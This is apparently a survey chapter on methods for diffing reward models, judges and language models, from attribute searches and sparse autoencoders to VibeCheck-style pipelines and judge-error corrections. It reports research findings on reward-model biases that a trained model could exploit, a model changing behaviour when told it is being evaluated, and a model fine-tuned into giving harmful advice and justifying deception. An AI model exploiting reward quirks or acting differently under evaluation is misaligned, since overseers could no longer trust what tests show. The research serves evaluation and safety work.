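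Even if the advantage is real, its cause is uncertain. The variations may improve because the language model can see how earlier attempts performed. But an attribute that survives all five rounds must also do well on five samples of prompts, whereas best-of-N selects on one. Repeated testing removes attributes that did well by chance, and it would do so even if the variations were no better than the originals. Retesting the leading attributes from best-of-N on new prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

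### What the search can miss

The proposer works only from the sampled responses. It has no example of an attribute that none of them have, and an attribute that all of them have can't explain why some scored higher than others.

Wang and colleagues tested this step by planting known preferences. They chose three attributes that a simple pattern search can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They used one reward model as both models and made the two disagree by adding a fixed bonus to the first model's score for every response with the attribute and subtracting the same amount from the second's. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of everything else in a response, then counted how often the proposer named the planted attribute.

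The success rate depended heavily on how common the attribute was in the samples. It was highest when many responses had the attribute and many did not, and it fell as the attribute became very rare or very common. Each estimate rests on only ten trials, so the details are uncertain. For example, eight successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 49 and 94 per cent.

In the experiment with noise, which used only the affirmative openings, the proposer often named the right attribute even when the noise almost hid the planted preference. The researchers infer that the proposer does not limit itself to features that separate high scores from low ones. A language model asked for suspicious features of chatbot prose may well mention "Certainly!" whatever the scores are. The test therefore shows that the proposer can name familiar faults, but is much weaker evidence that the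 proposer would notice an unfamiliar one.

GPT-5 mini found triple spaces in 0.0 per cent of the sampled responses, so the proposer probably never saw an example. The attribute took four generations to reach its final form. A variation doesn't have to describe anything in the samples, because the rewriter can create examples of it for the test. Four other candidates among the 17 also had a rate of 0.0 per cent, including the checklist for reporting somebody to the police. These cases are better evidence that iteration helps than the comparison with best-of-N is, although the researchers did not check whether best-of-N would have found the same attributes.

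Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably did not find all of the reward model's biases, since it found some in only seven topics, but that it probably did not miss any "obvious and pervasive" ones. Their follow-up on triple spaces casts doubt on the second conclusion. The reward model clearly favoured triple spaces on 11 of the 20 topics, and more strongly on conspiracy theories and AI consciousness than on politics, yet they appear among the 17 candidates only for politics. The follow-up did not include the judge, but the judge picked the triple-spaced version in 2 per cent of political pairs, so it is unlikely to have favoured it on other topics. The search therefore probably missed this preference on most of the topics where it could have found it.

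Finding the attribute on one topic was enough in this case, because the researchers could then test it on all the others. Searching many topics is therefore useful even if each search is unreliable, and an attribute found on one topic is worth testing on the rest. The models may still disagree on a topic where the search finds no candidates.

### The judge, the reward model and the prompts

The ten attributes are solid evidence that the reward model and the judge disagree. Whether they are faults of the reward model depends on whether the judge is right, and the study collected no human verdicts. Hardly anybody would ask for human verdicts on triple spaces or invented quotations, which are easy cases.

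The mental health suggestion is harder to assess. Of the ten attributes, it had the largest effect on the reward, and the judge preferred the version without it in roughly four pairs out of five. In one pair, a user believes that aircraft trails are a cover for population control. The original response says only "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds that the user might consider speaking to a professional if this is causing distress. Some people would find the addition condescending, and others would find it kinder than the bare refusal. People might also disagree about the checklist for reporting misconduct to the police, although a user who has just asked how to cheat in an exam is unlikely to welcome it. For attributes like these, a sample of human verdicts would be more useful than further calls to the judge.

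The reward model suits a demonstration. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), its developers' report, describes a family of reward models built on several language models. The two 8-billion-parameter versions based on Llama 3.1 outperformed every other model in the comparison, and one of them led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, when Fein and colleagues carried out their study. A reward model can evidently score highly on a benchmark and still favour triple spaces.

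But Wang and colleagues tested only this family, again because of the cost of the judge, and the preference could be a peculiarity of Skywork's training data. Some other faults are more widespread. Fein and colleagues found that the hedging result held for all five reward models they studied, three of which share Skywork's training method but use different underlying language models, while the other two come from different developers. They also report new problems with the order of answers and with a preference for the "styles" of particular models. These findings make it likely that a search on another family would find something, but not that it would find the same ten attributes.

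The synthetic prompts allowed more control, but no real user wrote them, and some were off topic. Of five prompts that the researchers drew at random from "assistance with common unethical behavior", one was about whether public libraries offer free film streaming, and another was about how to stream legally and safely on public Wi-Fi. Averages for that topic therefore include harmless requests. The responses are also a limitation because they came from six fairly small or old models, whereas in training a reward model scores responses from the model being trained. The comparison also doesn't establish whether a trained model would pick up any of these preferences.

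### Attributes from existing preference data

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the reward model for sparse autoencoder latents that raised the reward and described something undesirable. They had less success with this than with the search, but still consider the approach viable. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) got useful results by applying sparse autoencoders instead to the differences between pairs of responses that people had already compared.

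Movva and colleagues published their preprint in October 2025, before Wang and colleagues' search. Their method starts with a dataset in which each prompt has two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists represents how the responses differ. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 latents, about four of which are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs that strongly activate a latent and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". To test the description, the researchers have a smaller model apply it to 300 new pairs, and they keep the latent only if the model's answers correlate with the latent's activity.

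They then estimate how each latent relates to people's choices, using a formula that also accounts for length:

probability that A wins = σ(α + β × latent + γ × difference in length)

σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The sign of β shows whether the feature goes with winning or losing, and its size shows how strongly. The proposer in Wang and colleagues' search works from a handful of responses at a time. This method uses the whole dataset at once and needs a language model only to name the features the autoencoder has found.

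A reward model trained on the same data did better than guessing, and the latents captured about two-thirds of that improvement. In one dataset, annotators wrote explanations of their choices. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active latents, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive latents chosen at random. This suggests that the descriptions capture a good part of what people care about, but far from all of it.

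Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found groups of people with opposite preferences. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' responses, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points at equal length. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, which the annotators of two other datasets marked down. These results are the same kind as a positive R(A) with a J(A) below 0.5, except that the disagreement is between groups of people. Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model, which may give it contradictory signals.

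The method doesn't require the choices to come from people. An investigator could have a reward model and a judge choose between the same pairs of responses, then compare the two values of β for each latent. Both values would describe choices, so they would be on the same scale. The comparison would cover only attributes that vary between the responses in the dataset.

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which a dataset can capture because its paired responses differ on the attribute, from expressed preferences, which show up in people's choices. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, for example, we can't tell from the choices whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Annotators received identical instructions for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, but the responses were made differently. PRISM's were sampled independently from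 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from prompting a single model for four responses with "diverse values", and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they recommend sustainable options. Wang and colleagues sampled independently from six models, so their proposer, as with PRISM, may have been shown plenty of variation in style and refusals but little in values. Asking one model for deliberately varied responses would be an easy addition to the search.

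*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method for extracting descriptions from choices, uses a language model to condense preference data into written principles, which AI annotators then help to evaluate. Principles, latents and attributes all describe patterns in the data, but showing that a pattern causes anyone's choice requires intervening on the text. Movva and colleagues make the same caveat, and add that a model can learn from a feature whether or not it causes the choice.

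### From a pattern in the data to a preference in a model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks whether each program matches the description of its pattern, and the first repairs any that don't. The researchers then run the surviving programs on the data and look for patterns that occur with one category more often than chance would explain. A pattern must pass this test on two separate portions of the data.

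They then test whether a particular classifier depends on the pattern by editing texts to remove it, while preserving the meaning, and measuring how much the classifier's prediction changes. One experiment compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT's predictions but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's. This result is a model diff, and an analysis of the shared training data could not have produced it. In the data, the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the test did not show that either classifier relied on this pattern.

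Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of the method to RewardBench 2, labelling each response as preferred or rejected. This experiment used no reward model, so the results concern only the benchmark. In the safety part, the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high for responses with an apologetic refusal phrase as for those without one. Longer responses and heavier formatting were associated with rejection in one part, and a teacherly opening with preference in another. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

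The refusal result is less damning than it looks from the number, because refusing a harmful request is often the right answer on a safety test. A reward model that favours refusals there may be scoring responses correctly. Similarly, when the researchers applied UNMASK to film reviews, words of praise or complaint correlated with the reviews' labels, as expected, but none of the 13 patterns they could test turned out to be a shortcut for the classifier.

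An attribute written as a program has an unambiguous meaning, gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run. Triple spaces would be ideal to detect this way. But no one-line program can determine whether a quotation is invented, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't capture differences of meaning, topic and style. Only a few of the ten attributes in Wang and colleagues' table could be written as code without changing their meaning.

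He et al. use the intervention to create training data for RewardExplainer, a language model that reads two responses and the reward model's ranking of them, then lists specific features that might explain the ranking. The explainer first learns to imitate examples from GPT-4o. It then produces several sets of candidate features for each pair of responses, and the researchers test each feature by adding and removing it. They use the features that pass both tests as examples of good explanations and an equal number of failed features as examples of bad ones. Further training on these examples makes the explainer more likely to write good explanations.

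Wang and colleagues' search has to start again for every reward model and every topic. A trained explainer can comment on a new pair in one pass, although it too needs training for each reward model. For one reward model, further training after imitation raised the share of features that passed both tests from about 32 per cent to between 44 and 48 per cent, depending on the explainer. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so an investigator would have to check each one before relying on it.

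To look for general tendencies, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, filtered them with counterfactual tests and grouped them. They arrived at six potential biases:

- padding an answer with redundant explanation
- more formal or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- mentioning adjacent uses that nobody asked about
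- more assertive phrasing, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect"
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The list is plausible, but it describes what one model favours, not a measured disagreement between two models. Wang and colleagues count a judge's verdicts on pairs, whereas He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help decide which features seemed unrelated to real quality. Some of the six features could improve some answers, since repeating a user's constraints can show that the answer takes them into account. An investigator could find out whether two models disagree about these features by measuring J(A) for each one with the second model in the comparison.

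He and colleagues tested whether such features help repair reward models. They inserted the suspect features into responses that people had rejected, and trained three reward models to keep ranking those responses below the preferred ones. On RewardHackBench, which measures how well a reward model resists superficial tricks, this targeted data raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on targeting the suspect features. Another of the three, a small Skywork-V2 model, reached 78.0 per cent with the targeted data and 77.6 per cent with the ordinary data.

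## Describing and testing differences between two models' answers

When both models write answers and neither scores them, an investigator can't compute R(A) or J(A), so they send both models the same prompts and look for behaviours that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's. A language model usually proposes hypotheses about these differences, and a judge then checks them on answers the proposer has not seen.

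### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents the system that later researchers have adapted or used as a baseline. It calls a difference between models a vibe, meaning an axis along which two texts can differ in a way that people notice. Each end of the axis has a description, as in "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly". A judge compares two answers to the same prompt and gives a score of 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is higher, and 0 if the answers are similar or the axis doesn't apply.

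GPT-4o proposes the vibes after reading answers to a few prompts at a time. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then score a separate set of answer pairs. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The system drops a vibe as too vague if the judges' Cohen's kappa is below 0.2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It also drops a vibe that doesn't distinguish the models, meaning that its average score, which Dunlap and colleagues call the separability score, is less than 0.05 away from zero.

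A simple classifier then uses the scores to predict which model wrote which answer. The system sends the pairs the classifier gets wrong back to GPT-4o and asks for axes not yet on the list. After three to five rounds, new axes no longer help much.

If people have also voted on the answers, a second classifier can predict their votes from the same scores. Dunlap and colleagues tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, to find out why Llama-3-70b was as popular there as models that beat it on standard tests. Llama was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and visitors tended to prefer answers with these traits. The vibes identified which model wrote an answer 80 per cent of the time and predicted the vote 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ten generic axes, which GPT-4o had listed as common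 differences between models, identified the model 72 per cent of the time and predicted votes about equally well, so finding vibes by reading the answers helped to tell the models apart but not to explain what people liked.

The maths experiment comes closest to showing a behaviour that one model produces and another marks down. Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama-3-405b on problems that both had solved correctly. Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at great length. The judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured GPT-4o's answer in 76 per cent of cases, and over-explaining counted against an answer. However, GPT-4o was judging its own answers, and the researchers acknowledge that judges can favour their own outputs.

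They also compared the system's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The annotators' observations were summarized in ten points, and VibeCheck reproduced most of them. It missed that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question while people digress, and that ChatGPT may make up facts, which is probably the point a user would most want to know. Repeated runs can also produce different vibes, so a vibe's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the models don't differ in that way.

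### Clustering the differences

Kempf and colleagues turned the approach into a pipeline that needs no votes. They collected one answer from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used 500 other prompts for testing. The pipeline has five steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers and lists the differences, for example "Model A is more verbose".
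2. A program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with one neutral placeholder and keeps a record of the original names.
3. A clustering algorithm compares embeddings of the differences and groups those with similar meanings.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises each group as a single hypothesis, specific enough to test on new answers.
5. The program looks up the original names. The hypothesis goes to the model that most of the group's differences named, but if that model accounts for less than 65 per cent of them, the program discards the group.

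Hiding the models' names prevents an inconsistent difference from looking like a consistent one. Suppose 300 of the differences concern verbosity, with model A wordier in 160 and model B wordier in 140. If the names were left in, the algorithm might form two groups, each of which would look like a consistent finding. With the names hidden, it forms one group, split 53 to 47, which the 65 per cent rule removes.

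The rule can also hide a real difference. If model A is more formal about programming and model B about cooking, the group splits evenly. Running the pipeline separately on each topic, as Wang and colleagues did with their search, would preserve the difference.

A judge then checks each hypothesis against the answers it came from. The judge sees the prompt and both answers in random order, and doesn't know which model the hypothesis names. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that pass, so it measures only how often the pipeline described its own data correctly. The test on new prompts comes afterwards.

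### A third model as reader

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find differences between two models' answers. Investigators normally train an autoencoder on the model they want to understand, but here the activations come from a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes the answers. The latents therefore describe the text rather than the internals of the model that generated it, so the method is output-only even though it uses activations.

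The autoencoder has about 65,000 latents. For each answer, the researchers record which latents become active on at least one token, and for each latent they calculate

frequency difference = share of A's answers that activate it − share of B's answers that activate it

The method takes up to 200 latents with the largest differences, ignoring differences below three percentage points. A language model writes a new description of each latent from passages that activate it and passages that don't, then condenses the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses.

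The reader has to process each answer only once, however many comparisons follow. This method used 3.5 million tokens to contrast single models with nine others, while two pipelines based on VibeCheck used more than 25 million each. The difference was smaller for a single pair of models, where this method used 0.7 million tokens and the two pipelines used 1.3 and 1.7 million.

Grok-4 differed from the nine other models mainly in how it ended its answers. It made a polite offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which did so second most often. It also asked for clarification more often. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before.

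Gemini 2.5 Pro opened its answers with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" 51 points more often than its nearest rival. One of the VibeCheck-style pipelines described what looks like the same habit as "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", and with that wording the judge found a gap of only 13 points. Jiang, Sun and colleagues report that their method finds larger differences on average than the pipelines do. This example suggests that part of the advantage comes from more exact wording, because a vague description also fits many other models' answers.

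The researchers also compared a model with itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash used structured, step-by-step thinking on programming questions 19 percentage points more often when told "You are being evaluated" than when given no message. A message that it was being deployed had a similar effect, and raised the share of answers that opened with an explicit plan by 17 points. Much of the change may therefore come from adding either message, so an investigator would need to compare the two directly to isolate the effect of mentioning evaluation.

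Kempf and colleagues adapted this method for their comparison. The original reader receives only the answers, but the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the prompt was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues therefore gave the reader the prompt as well, but counted only the latents active on the answer. They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the output of the clustering pipeline.

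Answer length can still bias both versions. They count a latent as present if it is active anywhere in the answer, so a long answer has more chances to activate it than a short one. If one model writes far more than the other, many latents will look characteristic of that model for this reason alone.

### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang, Sun and colleagues judge a hypothesis by how much more often the behaviour occurs in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues object that this number combines two separate qualities. Over n new prompts, let c be the number of the judge's verdicts for the model that the hypothesis names and w the number for the other model. The remaining verdicts are "neither". Then

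frequency: f = (c + w) / n

accuracy: acc = c / (c + w)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour is there to be judged. Accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model when it is. The single score, which Kempf and colleagues write as vfd (for verified frequency difference), is

vfd = (c − w) / n

Since c is acc × (c + w) and w is (1 − acc) × (c + w), subtracting gives c − w = (c + w)(2acc − 1). Dividing by n gives

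vfd = f × (2acc − 1)

A low frequency and a low accuracy can therefore produce the same score. The table applies Kempf and colleagues' example to 500 prompts.

| Hypothesis | c | w | Neither | f | acc | vfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, always points the right way | 50 | 0 | 450 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Always present, barely informative | 275 | 225 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The first hypothesis could describe a dangerous habit that one model shows in a tenth of its conversations, while the second describes something both models do all the time, one of them slightly more. The evidence for the first is also stronger. A fair coin would practically never come up heads 50 times out of 50, but it comes up heads at least 275 times in 500 throws about once in 70 attempts. With 40 hypotheses to test, one result like the second would not be surprising.

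VibeCheck's separability score is the same quantity, so both kinds of hypothesis pass its threshold of 0.05. The win rate J(A) has the same problem. It counts a tie as half a win, so it equals 0.5 + (c − w) / 2n, and a win rate of 0.55 could come from either row of the table.

### Interest and abstraction

A hypothesis such as "one model gives better responses" can be frequent and accurate but still useless. Kempf and colleagues therefore had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) rate every hypothesis from 1 to 5 on two further qualities, and averaged the ratings.

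Interestingness is how much the difference would matter to a researcher or developer. Raters must assume that the hypothesis is true, and they consider its likely impact, its novelty, how specific it is and whether it suggests something to do next. Abstraction is the level at which the hypothesis describes behaviour. A hypothesis about particular words or punctuation marks is rated 1, one about the organisation of sentences and paragraphs is rated 3, and one about general tendencies, such as how a model handles uncertainty, is rated 5. More abstraction is not always better, since a claim about punctuation is much easier to test than one about attitude.

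The researchers acknowledge that both qualities are subjective and that human raters might disagree too. They use the ratings to rank hypotheses and attach little meaning to the absolute values. The results for a deliberately damaged model show that even the rankings can be odd.

### The two methods on the same answers

The damaged model was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training is known to cause harmful behaviour well outside finance. The table gives shortened versions of some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model.

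| Method | The fine-tuned model ... | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Clustering | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Clustering | invents facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| Reader model | gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
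| Reader model | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The plainest statement of it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts. Its vfd is 0.034, so a filter using VibeCheck's threshold of 0.05 would have removed it. The reader-model version also covers milder cases and applied to five times as many prompts.

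The interest ratings are hard to defend here. The raters gave 2.67 to the hypothesis that a model gives dangerous advice, and 4.33 to one about connecting words such as "as", "or" and "and". They may have rated the second higher because it was more specific. A developer who read only the top-rated hypotheses would still have learned about the harm in this case, but indirectly.

Only the clustering pipeline reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, and found an average of 68 per answer, compared with 496 for the original model. A method built on token-level latents may have missed this difference because no single token marks an answer as short.

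They then compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A pattern search confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's. The share of answers with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent, an increase that only the reader-model method reported directly.

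The methods described the tables at different levels of abstraction. The clustering pipeline's hypothesis was that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which was rated 3.0 for abstraction. The reader model's hypothesis was about the pipe and hyphen characters that draw a table in plain text, and was rated 1.33. Clustering also produced more abstract hypotheses across all the experiments, with average ratings between 3.8 and 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the reader model. A comparison based on token scores also found mostly formatting.

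The two methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interest, and the clustering pipeline usually had the higher acceptance rate. Both averaged above 87 per cent accuracy on the two fine-tuned models (Qwen and the Gemma version that assumes a female user), but on the Gemini versions clustering averaged 63 per cent and the reader model 72 per cent. Ordinary product updates seem to produce subtler or more changeable differences than deliberate damage does.

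These results are consistent with those of Jiang, Sun and colleagues, whose method had its clearest advantage when they compared one model with nine others. When they compared pairs of models, the hypotheses from the language-model pipelines covered about as many answers as those from their method, or slightly more. An investigator comparing two models therefore loses little by starting with the simpler pipeline. The reader model is worth adding for small details, or when there are many models to compare.

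### Blinded tests in matched contexts

VibeCheck and the clustering pipeline rely on thresholds chosen by the researchers, such as 0.05 or 65 per cent. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal statistical test instead. It compares an original model with a modified version to look for unintended changes.

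The researchers first sort the prompts into groups on related subjects, called contexts. Both models answer the same prompts in each context, so a difference can't arise because one model got more questions about religion, for example. GPT-5 then reads 20 answers from each model in one context and writes a hypothesis of up to about 100 words about how they differ.

The test uses prompts that GPT-5 has not seen, drawn from the same context. A cheaper judge model receives the hypothesis, a prompt and one answer to it, but is not told which model wrote the answer. It scores how well the answer fits the description of the original model, from 0 to 100. The researchers summarise the scores as an AUC, which is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis does not help tell the models apart,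 and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, gives the probability of an AUC this high by chance. With 135 contexts there are 135 such p-values, and a Bonferroni correction would require each to be below 0.05 / 135, or about 0.0004. Pope and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

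p-value at rank i ≤ (i / number of tests) × 0.05

and accepts that hypothesis along with all those ranked above it. If the 108th p-value out of 135 is the last to pass, its threshold is 0.04, a hundred times the Bonferroni limit. In exchange, the researchers accept that some findings will be false, but on average no more than 5 per cent of those on the list.

The number of answers judged determines how small a difference the test can detect. Under the strictest threshold, the lowest significant AUC is about 0.72 with 80 judgements per hypothesis and 0.60 with 400. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many judgements. This costs about nine US cents per hypothesis, which is affordable.

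The p-values may be too low for one set of prompts, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. It has only 817 questions, so the researchers sampled between 20 and 100 answers to each. They kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, which prevents leakage. But answers to the same question resemble each other, and the significance test treats them as independent.

### Recovering 36 personas

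To check that the method works, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring wealth, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using only contexts about the other 35 subjects. In one example, the question was whether same-sex attraction is natural. The model without the instruction cited science while the instructed one cited the Vedas, and the resulting hypothesis mentioned a "Hindu-dharma lens".

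Nearly every context produced a hypothesis that passed the test, and the average AUC was 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each hypothesis named the injected persona. At least one hypothesis did in every run, and on average 65 per cent of the contexts produced one.

The 65 per cent is much better evidence than the perfect record, because a judge that wrongly accepted one hypothesis in ten would find at least one match among 35 incorrect hypotheses about 97 per cent of the time. When two of the authors labelled 60 hypotheses, one agreed with the judge on 83 per cent and the other on 77 per cent, and they agreed with each other on 77 per cent. The judge is thus about as reliable as a person on this question, but it could still accept many false matches.

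Recovery varied widely between personas. Contexts recovered the wish to influence the world 88 per cent of the time but opposition to LGBTQ rights only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model tended to avoid playing the second persona.

In the remaining 35 per cent of contexts, almost all the hypotheses passed the statistical test and separated the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90, but they described related traits and missed the cause. Pope and colleagues caution that a validated hypothesis helps a judge to tell the models apart but may still contain false clauses. A 100-word hypothesis may pass because of a single accurate clause. Kempf and colleagues' one-sentence hypotheses are less prone to this problem, although some also join two claims.

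### Distillation, editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real modifications. They took prompts from 135 categories of statements about personality and values, from TruthfulQA, and from BOLD, a collection of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Personality and values (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
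|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another. Here the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled version worked through questions step by step. It also kept to the subject, described itself as an AI without goals of its own and rejected harmful suggestions more consistently. The researchers suggest that these behaviours came from DeepSeek along with the reasoning.

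A yes-or-no questionnaire would have missed part of this change. On statements expressing narcissism, the probability of agreeing shifted by only 0.04, but the hypothesis for that category had an AUC of 0.90. This was because the distilled model analysed the statements, while the original bluntly endorsed or rejected them and added anecdotes and flattery.

In the knowledge-editing case, the researchers made ten edits to Llama-3-8B using ROME, which alters a model's weights to change single facts. One edit made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Another put someone else's last home in Tajikistan. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36 to 98 per cent, so the edits worked by the usual measure. But the edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about film and television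 actors, it described them as exiles, political prisoners and victims of assassination.

The model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales, possibly because the edits were written as short structured questions. In some contexts it was more likely to justify deception and harm. The yes-or-no questionnaire again showed almost no change, with an average shift of about 0.015. Diffing is useful for finding behaviours that an evaluator would be unlikely to think of testing, such as unprompted remarks about Albania.

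The last modification was a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the hypotheses about personality and values passed, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences where there are few to find. On BOLD, the modified model more often left sentences unfinished or filled them with vague or wrong details, though none of the ten or so hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. This effect on sentence completion was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, and the researchers found it only because they had included prompts that ask for facts about people and organisations.

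### What judge errors do to the numbers

All these figures depend on verdicts from a language model. A judge can miss a behaviour that is there, and it can report one that isn't. Let q1 be the share of answers with the behaviour that the judge recognises (its sensitivity), and q0 the share of answers without it that the judge correctly clears (its specificity). If the true rate of the behaviour is θ, the judge will on average report a rate of

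p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model showed some behaviour in 3.4 per cent of its answers, this judge would flag it in about 32 per cent, and nine-tenths of those flags would be false. Such errors most distort estimates of rare behaviours, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

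Comparing two models removes part of the error, provided that the judge is equally reliable on both. The false alarms then cancel, which leaves

reported difference = true difference × (q0 + q1 − 1)

The factor in brackets is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The judge in the example has an index of 0.6, so it would understate every difference by 40 per cent but get the direction right.

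*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the judge is not equally reliable on both models. Suppose that model A invents facts in 10 per cent of its answers and model B in 20 per cent, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these answers from either model. Suppose also that, because of A's writing style, the judge wrongly flags 20 per cent of A's sound answers but only 5 per cent of B's. The judge will then flag 27 per cent of A's answers and 22 per cent of B's, so A will look worse even though it invents facts half as often.

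Fiedler found large gaps of this kind in real data. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its Youden's index was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09, barely better than guessing, on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The judges did better on maths, but the difference between the two models was still 4.6 percentage points by Mistral Large's raw verdicts, when the true difference was 0.3 points in the other direction.

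An investigator who has labelled some answers by hand can estimate q0 and q1 and solve the first formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It divides by Youden's index, so a small index magnifies every error in the estimates. To save on labelling, an investigator might estimate q0 and q1 on one model's answers and reuse them for the other's. In Fiedler's case study, reusing the estimates produced a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

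Blinding limits the harm a poor judge can do. If two models wrote in the same way, a judge that didn't know which model wrote each answer could favour one only by chance. So if a difference passes a blinded test on new prompts, the models very probably do differ in some way, but the judge may describe the difference wrongly. For instance, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers were a seventh of the usual length, and a judge might mistake brevity for overconfidence, which would inflate the score of the hypothesis about simple, overconfident solutions.

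Kempf and colleagues told their judge not to use outside knowledge, so it was poorly placed to decide whether an answer had invented facts. The 71 per cent accuracy of their hypothesis about invented facts therefore deserves little weight. The judge also had to work through four tie-breakers before it could answer "neither". This probably raises frequency and lowers accuracy, because it forces a choice between answers that hardly differ. They also found that the judge was inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female reader.

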